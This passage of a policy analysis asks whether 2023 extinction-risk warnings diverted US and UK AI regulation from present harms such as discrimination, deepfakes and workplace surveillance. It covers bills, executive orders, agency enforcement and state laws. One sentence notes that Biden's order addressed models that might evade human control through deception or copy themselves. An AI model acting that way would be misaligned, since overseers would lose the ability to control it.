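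### The bills of 2023 sorted by harm

TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker* (2024), which a lobbying firm compiled in January 2024, lists 17 House bills and 19 Senate bills from 2023, with a date and short description for each. Six bills appear in both chambers, so the list contains 30 different bills.

The table puts each of the 30 bills in one row, according to the main harm in TRP's description. Bills to study or regulate AI without naming a particular harm go under general oversight. Bills that mostly fund AI, promote its use or serve the military go in the last row.

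| Main subject | Number | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Political deepfakes | 3 | REAL Political Advertisements; Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition; Protect Elections from Deceptive AI |
| Disclosure of AI-generated content | 3 | AI Labeling; AI Disclosure; Advisory for AI-Generated Content |
| Likeness and copyright | 0 | None introduced; one draft (NO FAKES) |
| Workplace | 1 | No Robot Bosses |
| Government's own use of AI | 5 | Transparent Automated Governance; ASSESS AI; AI LEAD; Federal AI Risk Management; Oversee Emerging Technology |
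| Consumers, online platforms and fraud | 5 | Algorithmic Accountability; Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency; Digital Consumer Protection Commission; AI Shield for Kids; Preventing Deep Fake Scams |
| Catastrophic risk | 3 | Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI; AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment; Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to AI Threats |
| General oversight | 3 | National AI Commission; AI Accountability; AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability |
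| Research, adoption and defense | 7 | CREATE AI; SAFE AI Research Grants; AI Bug Bounty; Five AIs; Healthy Technology; Tech to Save Moms; a bill on border technology |

By this classification, 17 of the 30 bills address present harms and three address catastrophic risk. Members introduced 13 of the 17 after the extinction statement of 30 May. They might have introduced more without the statement, but there is no sign here that they stopped writing bills about present harms after it.

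Several of the present-harms bills are close to what the critics had asked for. According to Mintz's *AI Legislation*, Senator Bob Casey's No Robot Bosses Act would have stopped employers from leaving decisions about workers entirely to software and required them to test such software every year for discriminatory effects. The Transparent Automated Governance Act would have required federal agencies to tell people when an automated system played a large part in a decision about them, such as one on benefits, housing or asylum, and to let them appeal. These requirements are nearly the same as the last two protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

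The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have required a notice on political ads containing AI-generated images or video. Its House sponsor, Yvette Clarke, had earlier proposed labels on doctored content of every kind. Lenhart, who had worked on technology policy in the House, explains in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023) that narrowing the bill highlighted the coming elections and sent it to the House Administration Committee, but left out a wide range of political content. As this example suggests, bills often shrink for procedural reasons that have nothing to do with a rival issue.

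The three catastrophic-risk bills were fairly modest. The nuclear bill would have prohibited federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". Richards and colleagues had cited such a rule as one that serves both sides. The other two bills would have directed health officials to assess and plan for the use of AI to make biological weapons and similar threats. None of the three would have imposed obligations on AI companies, so they don't support the critics' worry about rules written for imagined future models.

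### How far the tally depends on borderline cases

Several bills could go in another row. The SAFE AI Research Grants bill would have paid for work on "safe AI models", which could mean models that don't discriminate or models that don't escape control. The AI Bug Bounty Act would have rewarded people for finding flaws in powerful general-purpose models used by the Defense Department. The National AI Commission would have considered, among other things, how to oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose". The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have set special requirements for the highest-impact systems.

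Counting all four of these as catastrophic-risk bills raises that group from three to seven. Removing the three disclosure bills and the three government bills that mostly create offices or direct agencies to follow existing guidance cuts the present-harms group from 17 to 11. Even with every choice made in the critics' favor, more bills address present harms than catastrophic risk, though the gap is much smaller.

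TRP also left bills out. The best known is probably Casey's Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from using automated systems to predict workers' behavior outside their jobs. Casey introduced it in early February 2023, several weeks before the pause letter. Mintz lists it and two other omitted bills, one by Casey to create a White House task force on workplace surveillance and a pandemic-preparedness bill that included a study of AI's threats to health security. Adding all three would raise the workplace row from one bill to three and the catastrophic-risk row from three to four.

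The row for likeness and copyright is empty partly because of timing. In October 2023, four senators published a draft of the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or image, but they didn't introduce it that year. A House bill on the same subject, the No AI FRAUD Act, was introduced on 10 January 2024, according to Mintz. ChatGPT Is Eating the World covers a longer period and includes more bills of this kind. Of its 41 bills, 11 concern deepfakes and eight would require some disclosure of AI-generated content or training data.

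Using a different list would change the picture again, mainly because of what it excludes. Lenhart leaves out intellectual property and the workforce, so a tally based on that list would contain no workplace bills. The *AI Legislation Tracker* from American Action Forum, a think tank, sorts bills by intent and puts both the AI Disclosure Act and a bill requiring parents' consent for children's use of AI under "Enabling AI Use". Someone could use that heading to argue that Congress cared only about promoting the technology.

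### The same sponsors on both sides

The sponsors of the two kinds of bill overlap to a surprising extent. If the bills were competing for lawmakers' effort, one would expect some specialization, with some members writing about bias and others about biological weapons. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act on 13 July 2023. Among other things, it would have prohibited platforms from using algorithms to discriminate. Within six days he had also introduced the two biological-threat bills, both with the North Carolina Republican Ted Budd, and he was already the Senate sponsor of the nuclear bill. Casey, the Senate's most active author of workplace AI bills, also sponsored the pandemic bill.

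Similarly, in the House, Rashida Tlaib, Raúl Grijalva, Sheila Jackson Lee and Jamaal Bowman cosponsored both the algorithmic justice bill and the nuclear bill, according to *Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Pending Before the 118th Congress* (2023) by the New England Council, a regional business association.

Putting a name on a bill takes little effort, so this doesn't prove that Markey's office had time to push all four. But these members, at least, seem to have been concerned about several AI problems at once, which counts against the idea that interest in catastrophe replaced their interest in discrimination.

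Bills on catastrophic risk had the advantage of support from both parties. Budd joined Markey on the biological-threat bills, and the nuclear bill had several Republican supporters, whereas the House cosponsors that the New England Council names for the algorithmic justice bill were all Democrats. Safety groups had little to do with this difference, because a bill against discriminatory algorithms would have struggled to find Republican votes in any year.

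### What Lenhart saw change

The better evidence for the diversion charge is how lawmakers talked about the bills. Lenhart compared the 2023 bills with technology bills tracked in the previous Congress. The older bills mostly dealt with discrimination, privacy, manipulation, market power and opaque systems. By the summer of 2023, people were calling these problems "near-term risks" to distinguish them from "existential risks", and Lenhart described the new framing as the major shift of those months. The 2023 bills acknowledged both kinds of risk, in what Lenhart called "a scattered approach".

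In the same list, most of the substantial bills on data protection and algorithmic accountability are reintroductions with few or no changes for generative AI. As late as October, Lenhart knew of no newly written data protection bill. The new ideas in Congress were largely about labels, deepfakes and the government's own use of AI, and only in small part about catastrophe, though a critic could reasonably say that the older agenda was merely being recycled. Lenhart also thought it reasonable for Congress to address long-term threats through commissions and reports, which divert less effort from other work than a major bill does.

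In January 2024, Lenhart wrote in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024) that privacy, competition and social media bills had "struggled for attention" in 2023 while lawmakers started over on AI. This is one of the few statements from someone with recent experience inside Congress that attention was scarce and that existing proposals lost some of it. Lenhart blamed "the allure of newness". Schumer had decided that generative AI was so novel that it needed its own process, and advocates couldn't persuade enough people that existing bills would address many of its risks. On that account, ChatGPT diverted most of the attention, though extinction warnings may have added to the sense that everything was new.

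The bills that advanced in committee also give the critics little support. Hatz and colleagues note that the AI bills that got through committee were mainly about the government's own use of AI. Mintz lists the Transparent Automated Governance Act and a bill to train federal managers in AI as waiting on the Senate calendar, which means a committee had finished with them. The biological-threat bills that Markey introduced and the No Robot Bosses Act show no progress after being referred to committee.

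### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The table omits a 2023 framework for AI legislation because it was never a bill. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published it in early September, the week before the first Insight Forum. Its main proposal was an independent body that would license AI models, which brought it closer than anything else in the Senate that year to the remedy safety groups preferred.

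The senators' framework would have required licenses for two kinds of model. The first was "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, which fits the concern about ever more capable systems. The second was models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The licensing requirement owed more to the fear of runaway AI than any other part of the framework did, but it would also have covered one of the present-harms critics' central complaints.

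Most of the rest of the framework concerned products already in use. It would have made companies legally accountable for the harm their models caused. In June, the two senators had introduced a bill to remove generative AI from the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from many lawsuits over content. For transparency, the framework called for documentation of models, watermarks, a public record of serious incidents, and researcher access to the data needed to evaluate a model. Lenhart was particularly pleased about the researcher access. The framework would also have given consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data and a right to human review of important decisions, and it would have set strict limits on generative AI for children. The remaining part, on limiting exports of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries,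 belongs more to national security than to either side of the dispute.

The framework is therefore a poor example of diversion. Blumenthal and Hawley had clearly taken the extinction warnings seriously, as Blumenthal's July hearing showed, but their plan devotes more text to existing harms than to future ones. Four days after its release, Hawley was among the sponsors of the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The critics' remaining worry would have to be that licensing would dominate in practice, because it was the most ambitious part of the plan and would need a new agency to run it.

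None of TRP's 30 bills would have required a license for an AI model. Lenhart wrote in January 2024 that approval before release was "currently missing from the dialogue in Congress", which is accurate about the bills but overlooks the framework.

### Whether licensing protects large companies

Deborah Raji objected that only some companies could afford to comply with a licensing regime. Her objection is stronger because market leaders wanted one, which makes it reasonable to ask whether they expected it to keep out competitors. Sam Altman supported licensing, and so did Microsoft, which called for a new agency and for licenses to operate the most powerful models, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*.

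Supporters of licensing can reply that cost already kept most companies from training a model like GPT-4 in 2023, so a license requirement at that level would have applied to a handful of rich firms and left small developers alone. This reply depends on where the line is. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example without a numerical threshold, and as training gets cheaper, a line fixed at GPT-4's level takes in more developers. The reply also doesn't work for the other kind of license, which covered facial recognition and similar high-risk tools. Plenty of small companies sell these tools, and they would have faced the same paperwork as large ones. Anyone who cares about present harms might accept this burden on small companies.

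Licensing can also be used to restrain large companies. In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren and the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which included an office to license dominant platforms. Executives would have had to certify compliance every year with the bill's rules on competition, data protection, transparency and national security, or risk losing the license. Small firms would not have needed one. Whether licensing entrenches the biggest companies evidently depends on who needs the license and what they can lose it for. According to Lenhart, members also kept returning to the idea of a new agency because technology changes faster than Congress can amend statutes, so someone with expertise has to be able to update the rules.

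Mandatory licensing has had little success since. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release, and ML Strategies notes that the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing.

### The Senate roadmap and the shadow report

On 15 May 2024, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap based on their forums. It contained requests for committees to consider, explore or develop legislation, but almost no legislative text. Its most concrete figure was a recommended minimum of $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation.

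The roadmap is a better test of diversion than the number of bills, because leadership time was the scarcest thing in the Senate. Its eight sections largely followed the topics of the forums. In the section on guarding against AI risks, the senators asked committees to work out when developers should have to test models before releasing them. In the national security section, they asked for a better definition of artificial general intelligence and an assessment of how likely and how dangerous it was. Those passages would probably not have been there without the warnings of 2023. The other sections covered jobs, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and copyright, and the senators endorsed a comprehensive federal privacy law. The roadmap didn't call for licensing AI models.

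Advocates focused on present harms were nevertheless angry. Within days, civil-society groups including the AI Now Institute responded with what they called a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. Their main complaint was about industry influence. They argued that the senators had held months of closed meetings full of executives, then offered large sums for innovation and very little enforceable protection for workers, civil rights or competition.

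In May 2024, critics of Schumer's roadmap attacked its spending and its lack of binding rules, which is a different charge from the one Gebru and colleagues had made about the pause letter. If extinction risk had taken over Schumer's process, the critics had every reason to say so then, with the finished document available to cite. Their choice of argument doesn't settle the question, because campaigners concentrate on whatever will persuade the most readers, and some of these critics regard corporate power and talk of all-powerful AI as parts of one problem. But the roadmap's text supports their choice of target. The $32 billion in spending was a much bigger commitment than anything in it about extinction risk, and the safety groups had not obtained any binding rules from it either.

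### What became law

The first major federal AI law to come out of these years, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with a present harm. President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Margaret Mitchell had accused Geoffrey Hinton of skipping over this harm, among others. None of TRP's 30 bills from 2023 was about sexual deepfakes, so the number of bills on a subject is evidently a weak guide to what Congress will pass.

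Other bills are still pending. Robotics and Automation News' *US Congress debates 'no robot bosses' legislation* reports that a bipartisan group reintroduced the No Robot Bosses Act after the 2023 version stalled in committee. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed another bill against digital impersonation, the AI Fraud Accountability Act.

States passed far more AI laws than Congress. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Deepfake bills again had the most success. In MultiState's *AI Legislation, By The Numbers*, 25 of 40 newly enacted state laws were about deepfakes, and 23 states had a law on sexual deepfakes, political deepfakes, or both. These bills may have succeeded more because deepfakes are easy to understand and hardly anyone will defend them than because of any contest between the two camps.

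States later passed laws on catastrophic risk that were milder than licensing. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2025), requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to frontier companies and leave small developers largely alone, so Raji's objection to licensing is weaker against these laws.

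Colorado had passed a law on present harms, the critics' own subject, more than a year before California acted. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, requires companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It was the broadest state law of its kind. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about the burden on business, technology companies pressed for changes, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. The pressure on the law came from worries about cost and competitiveness, and extinction risk played no visible part.

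## Executive orders and agency action

Most AI bills of 2023 never left committee, but federal agencies could enforce existing laws against AI systems without waiting for Congress, and President Biden could give the agencies new instructions. If the extinction warnings diverted his administration, one would expect agencies to have done less about discrimination and surveillance after the spring, or Biden to have reserved his strictest measures for distant dangers.

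### Agency action before and after the pause letter

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission held a public hearing on AI in hiring on 31 January 2023, two months before the pause letter appeared. Suresh Venkatasubramanian testified. In February Biden signed an order on racial equity that told agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Crowell & Moring includes the order in a survey of the administration's early work on AI.

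On 25 April, four weeks after the letter, the commission issued a joint statement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division. The four agencies said that existing law covered automated systems and that they would enforce it. They warned about unrepresentative training data, models too opaque to check, and developers who don't know how customers will use their tools. The statement put no new duties on companies, but the agencies could sue them.

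Federal agencies continued to address present harms from AI after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. In August, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. In September, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on what lenders who use AI must tell the people they turn down.

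In December the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and customers in Black and Asian neighborhoods were more likely to be misidentified. Employees followed people around the store or accused them in front of their families, and once stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, which did more for the people its system had flagged than any bill introduced that year.

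These cases are weaker evidence about 2023 than their dates suggest. The employment commission had sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, and Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020, so the agencies had begun this work well before the pause letter. If the warnings did divert staff to other subjects in 2023, agencies would have brought fewer cases a year or two later, and by then a new administration was in charge.

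The White House's dealings with AI companies changed more visibly. In May it announced that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others would submit models to a public assessment. According to Crowell & Moring, the assessment would test how well the models matched the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test models for biological and cyber risks before release, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to share information about dangers with governments. Only one of the eight was about research on bias, discrimination and privacy.

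The July commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. This fits the critics' account quite well. In two months the administration had gone from measuring existing models against the Blueprint to collecting promises about future ones. But these were only promises, which no law had required the companies to make. Eight more companies signed in September, including Cohere, whose chief executive had made the diversion charge himself.

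### What Executive Order 14110 covered

Biden signed his order on 30 October. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and doesn't contain the word "extinction". The closest passages concern models that might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" and tests for whether a model could copy itself.

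In Biden's executive order, safety and security take up about eight and a half pages, workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy together take up about eight, and the government's own use of AI takes up another five. The safety pages aren't all about catastrophe, since Biden used some of them to ask for guidance on labeling AI-generated content and on preventing AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. Present harms therefore take up more of the order than catastrophic risk does.

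*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) reaches a similar result more systematically. The researchers read eight government policies and 16 company policies on generative AI line by line, and sorted the risks they found into 314 specific types within 45 broader categories. The caption to their chart of Biden's order maps it to 20 of the 45 categories, though the text beneath gives 16. European and Chinese rules each map to 23. Most of the order's categories come under headings such as discrimination, privacy, deception, child harm and economic harm. One of them, the displacement and disempowerment of workers, appears in no company policy and no other government's rules.

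However, a count of categories doesn't show what anyone has to do, and the researchers sometimes overlook this. They write that the order prohibited disempowering workers. The sentence they have in mind comes from Biden's statement of principles, which says that AI "should not be deployed in ways that undermine rights", and an employer could ignore it without breaking any law. They also write that companies training the largest models would have to carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Biden required companies to report the results of such tests, not to run them.

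The researchers found that only seven of the European Union's 23 categories came with binding duties. They made no such count for the American order, although they noted that it "largely imposes voluntary requirements".

### Who had to do what

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to the government. The table sorts the order's main provisions by whom they bound.

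| Subject | Whom the order bound | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models and computing clusters | Companies, through the Commerce Department | Report on training, security and test results |
| Foreign customers of American cloud providers | The Commerce Department, and cloud companies once it finished its rules | Report foreigners who train large models |
| Synthetic DNA | Federally funded life-science researchers | Buy only from suppliers that follow a screening framework |
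| Workers | The Labor Department and White House economists | Write reports, principles for employers and guidance on pay |
| Civil rights | Five departments | Coordinate enforcement, report on AI in criminal justice, and publish guidance on hiring, housing and benefits |
| Consumers, patients and students | The health, transportation and education departments | Write strategies and track clinical errors |
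| Privacy | Budget, standards and science agencies | Review purchases of personal data, write guidelines and fund research |
| Government's own use of AI | Agencies, except for national security systems | Follow minimum practices set by the budget office |

Of the provisions in the table, only those on large models and cloud customers put duties on companies in general. Biden based the reporting requirement for large models on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports. A company had to report any current or planned training, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how it protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

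Until the department set its own thresholds, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum speed.

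The order's sections on present harms often use weaker language. Biden told the Labor Department to publish "principles and best practices" on AI at work, and told other agencies to "consider" encouraging employers to adopt them. The Justice Department had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant-screening software that might break fair-housing law. In the privacy section, Biden asked for a review of the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, but put no limits on what companies collect.

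The order gave no instructions to independent regulators such as the FTC and the consumer bureau. Its definition of "agency" excludes them because presidents have traditionally not directed their work, so Biden could only "encourage" them to use their powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. The order also encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to act against AI-assisted robocalls. In February 2024 the commission ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices covers AI-generated ones, which made most such calls illegal without the recipient's consent. A fake Biden robocall before the New Hampshire primary probably did more to prompt that ruling than the order did.

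### The duty that fell on future models

The critics' best argument about the order is that its strictest requirement for companies applied to models nobody had built. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that September that 10²⁶ operations, later the order's reporting threshold, was "several times larger than any AI system made before". So no existing model exceeded the threshold when Biden signed the order, though a company planning such a model had to report its plans. The order promised only guidance to address wrongful rejections by tenant-screening software.

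There are fairly good legal reasons for this. Landlords, lenders and employers were already subject to civil-rights statutes, so guidance to them explained existing obligations. No law dealt with frontier models, so Biden needed a statute that let him demand information from their developers, and the Defense Production Act did. He had no comparable law for making every employer audit its hiring software. The reporting requirement was also light, though it is often cited as the toughest part of the order. A company that filed its reports could train and release any model it liked.

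But Biden also had some power that he didn't use against present harms. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, he told agencies that fund life-science research to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the screening framework. On hiring, he only asked the Labor Department for guidance to federal contractors. He could at least have tried a contract clause requiring them to test their hiring software for bias, which would have reached many large employers.

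The contrast between the provisions on DNA screening and hiring seems to me the closest the order comes to evidence that catastrophic risk got firmer treatment, but it isn't yet evidence of diversion. The hiring provision may have been softer because contractors were already forbidden to discriminate, and because business groups would have fought an audit requirement much harder than anyone would have fought DNA screening. Connecting the softer provision to the extinction warnings would require a draft of the order with a tougher hiring clause, or an official who remembers trading one away.

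### The budget office's rules

Biden's firmest measure on present harms covered the federal government's own use of AI. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to write rules for agencies, including minimum practices required wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. According to the order, some of these practices came from the Blueprint. OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, the day of Vice President Harris's London speech, and the final rules on 28 March 2024, the day of the deadline.

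The rules defined AI as "rights-impacting" if its output was a main basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. By 1 December 2024, an agency using such a system had to assess its effects, test it under realistic conditions, look for unfair differences between groups and reduce them, and keep monitoring it. The agency also had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where feasible, give them a way to reach a human reviewer. An agency that couldn't meet these requirements had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

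The White House published the Blueprint as a non-binding paper. Eighteen months later, and ten months after the extinction statement, much of it was binding on federal agencies. This work came out on schedule, whereas one would expect it to have stalled if the warnings had drawn the administration's attention away from present harms.

The rules had large gaps. They didn't cover national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum. They didn't apply to private landlords or employers, or to the local police departments behind most wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. They affected companies only as suppliers, because Biden told OMB to align agencies' AI contracts with the guidance. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement that would interfere with critical operations, so how strictly the rules applied depended heavily on who held that job.

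### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had helped write Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received a gift from Open Philanthropy in the month Biden signed it. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the account in a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before the signing. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mostly for the section on safety and security. Alstott gave that job title as his own in his testimony.

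Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in that testimony, which Alstott gave six weeks before the signing. Both texts are public, so this is easy to check.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order contained |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them, and identify anyone running a very large computation on them | Reporting of clusters, and planned rules on foreign customers only |
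| Require security against theft for models above 10²⁶ operations | Reports on whatever security a company had |
| Have independent assessors review frontier models before training and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Reports of companies' own test results |
| Create a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | Nothing in the section on safety |
| Make gene-synthesis companies identify their customers | A framework encouraging them to screen customers |
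| Screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Screening encouraged, with a purchasing condition on federally funded research |

Cruz credits RAND with too much. The order takes up five of the six subjects, mostly in a weaker form, and leaves out the most ambitious idea, a review that could stop a release. But the exact match on 10²⁶ is striking. Alstott had worked on technology at the White House before he joined RAND, so he and White House officials may have settled on the number in the same conversations. I still consider this the best-documented case of a safety-funded organization influencing federal policy in 2023. The evidence about the fellows in Senate offices is much weaker.

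RAND influenced the safety section. The sections on workers, civil rights and privacy are still there, and neither Cruz nor the reporting he cites describes anything that RAND's drafts displaced. The drafts may still have taken up officials' time, but there is no public account of how officials spent it.

Cruz had different worries from the present-harms critics. He thought the order would protect established AI companies, as Deborah Raji had said of licensing, and he pointed out Matheny's role in the trust that oversees Anthropic. But he also thought the administration wanted to use AI rules to censor speech, using "amorphous" harms such as disinformation as an excuse. On that point, he thought Biden paid too much attention to a present harm.

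He is also unreliable about the funding. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but most of its money came from Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is more careful about a related case. Matheny and the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan both had ties to Georgetown's CSET while they were in government, but the article acknowledges that this doesn't mean the think tank or its donors dictated their views.

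### How critics received the order

Several people on the present-harms side liked Biden's executive order. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology praised the administration for addressing both advanced models and the ways AI already affects people's rights. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who write about exaggerated claims for AI, thought the order was on balance good news for open development because it did not require licensing, a remedy they had worried about for months.

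Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023) called the order "appropriately ambitious" and said that even the order's loudest supporters knew signing it was only a beginning. Omidyar was one of the ten foundations behind that month's public-interest initiative. The American Civil Liberties Union was less satisfied, mainly because Biden had put off decisions about police and national security uses of AI. The order's text supports this complaint, since it calls for a report on policing and leaves national security to a future memorandum.

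These objections were mostly about delay, exemptions and weak enforcement. Advocates had practical reasons to be polite, since they wanted strong rules from OMB and the comment period was still open. Still, in these reactions, people who had spent the summer warning about distraction did not describe the administration's main AI document as an example of it.

### Revocation, and the return of frontier oversight

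President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Three days later he signed another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directing officials to review every policy and rule that agencies had adopted under the revoked one. The reporting duty and the civil-rights guidance were equally vulnerable because no new statute supported either. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for the company reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

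The rules on government use of AI partly survived. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced them with rules that still required testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI, but dropped the separate duties on algorithmic discrimination. The same month Trump told agencies to stop pursuing cases of disparate impact, where a practice unintentionally harms one group more than others. Biased software usually causes harm this way, so the change removed one of the main legal tools against it.

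In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as meant to "scale back and discourage" state rules that conflict with the administration's lighter approach to regulation. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. Republicans in Congress were among those who had objected to an earlier draft.

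The reception of frontier models changed after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed in the spring of 2026 how good AI had become at hacking. Technology executives resisted at first. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported in May that Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had helped talk Trump out of signing an order. This counts somewhat against the view that companies welcome rules on future models as a way to avoid rules on current ones.

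Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as a cybersecurity measure on its face. The order directed agencies to strengthen their own systems, evaluate what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and share information about software flaws. It also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. A Lawfare analysis co-written by Frazier called the provision on vetting models "conspicuously hands-off".

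Legally, this was weaker than Biden's reporting duty. Just Security points out that Trump invoked no statute that would let him require permission for a release, and argues that courts would quickly have blocked him if he had tried to require it without one. But his administration went much further in practice than Biden's had. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. By the end of the month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

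The foundation's writer had predicted that the voluntary program would become compulsory approval. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes an administration that rescinded Biden's requirements and then intervened company by company, without clear rules. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but haven't published it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found in October that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

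The safety groups' half of Biden's order fared better than the critics' half, but the part that came back was about national security. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting, and Trump's chief of staff pushed for the voluntary approach after meetings with Anthropic and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Mythos. These officials were responding to a model that could break into computer systems, which by then was as much a present harm as a future one.

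The Trump administration had a separate reason for removing the protections against discrimination. It objects to the legal idea behind them, that a tool can be unlawful because of its unequal results, and it applied that objection to hiring tests and lending as well as to AI.

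## The British summit and the EU's AI Act

The British government published its plan for regulating AI on 29 March 2023, the day after the pause letter became public. Seven months later, ministers and technology executives met at Bletchley Park to discuss, among other things, whether people could lose control of AI. Few governments changed their emphasis so quickly, so Britain is a likely place to find evidence that extinction warnings pushed present harms aside, if they did so anywhere. The European Union had already been writing its AI law for two years when the warnings came.

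### From the white paper to the Frontier AI Taskforce

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was a white paper, which in Britain is a statement of policy that may lead to a law. It set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, at first without new legislation. A legal duty on regulators to take the principles into account might follow "when parliamentary time allows", but ministers said they would drop the duty if the voluntary approach worked.

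Most of the white paper's examples of risk were present harms. In one, a fictional recruitment firm shortlists applicants with software that may discriminate against groups employers have rarely chosen. The equality and data-protection regulators would be encouraged to write joint guidance for such firms. The white paper cites existential risk as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger for a central unit to monitor.

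Britain's plan for biased software was therefore weak before the extinction warnings could have affected it. Ministers had already decided not to start with a law on present harms, and anyone who thinks extinction advocacy prevented one has to explain that decision.

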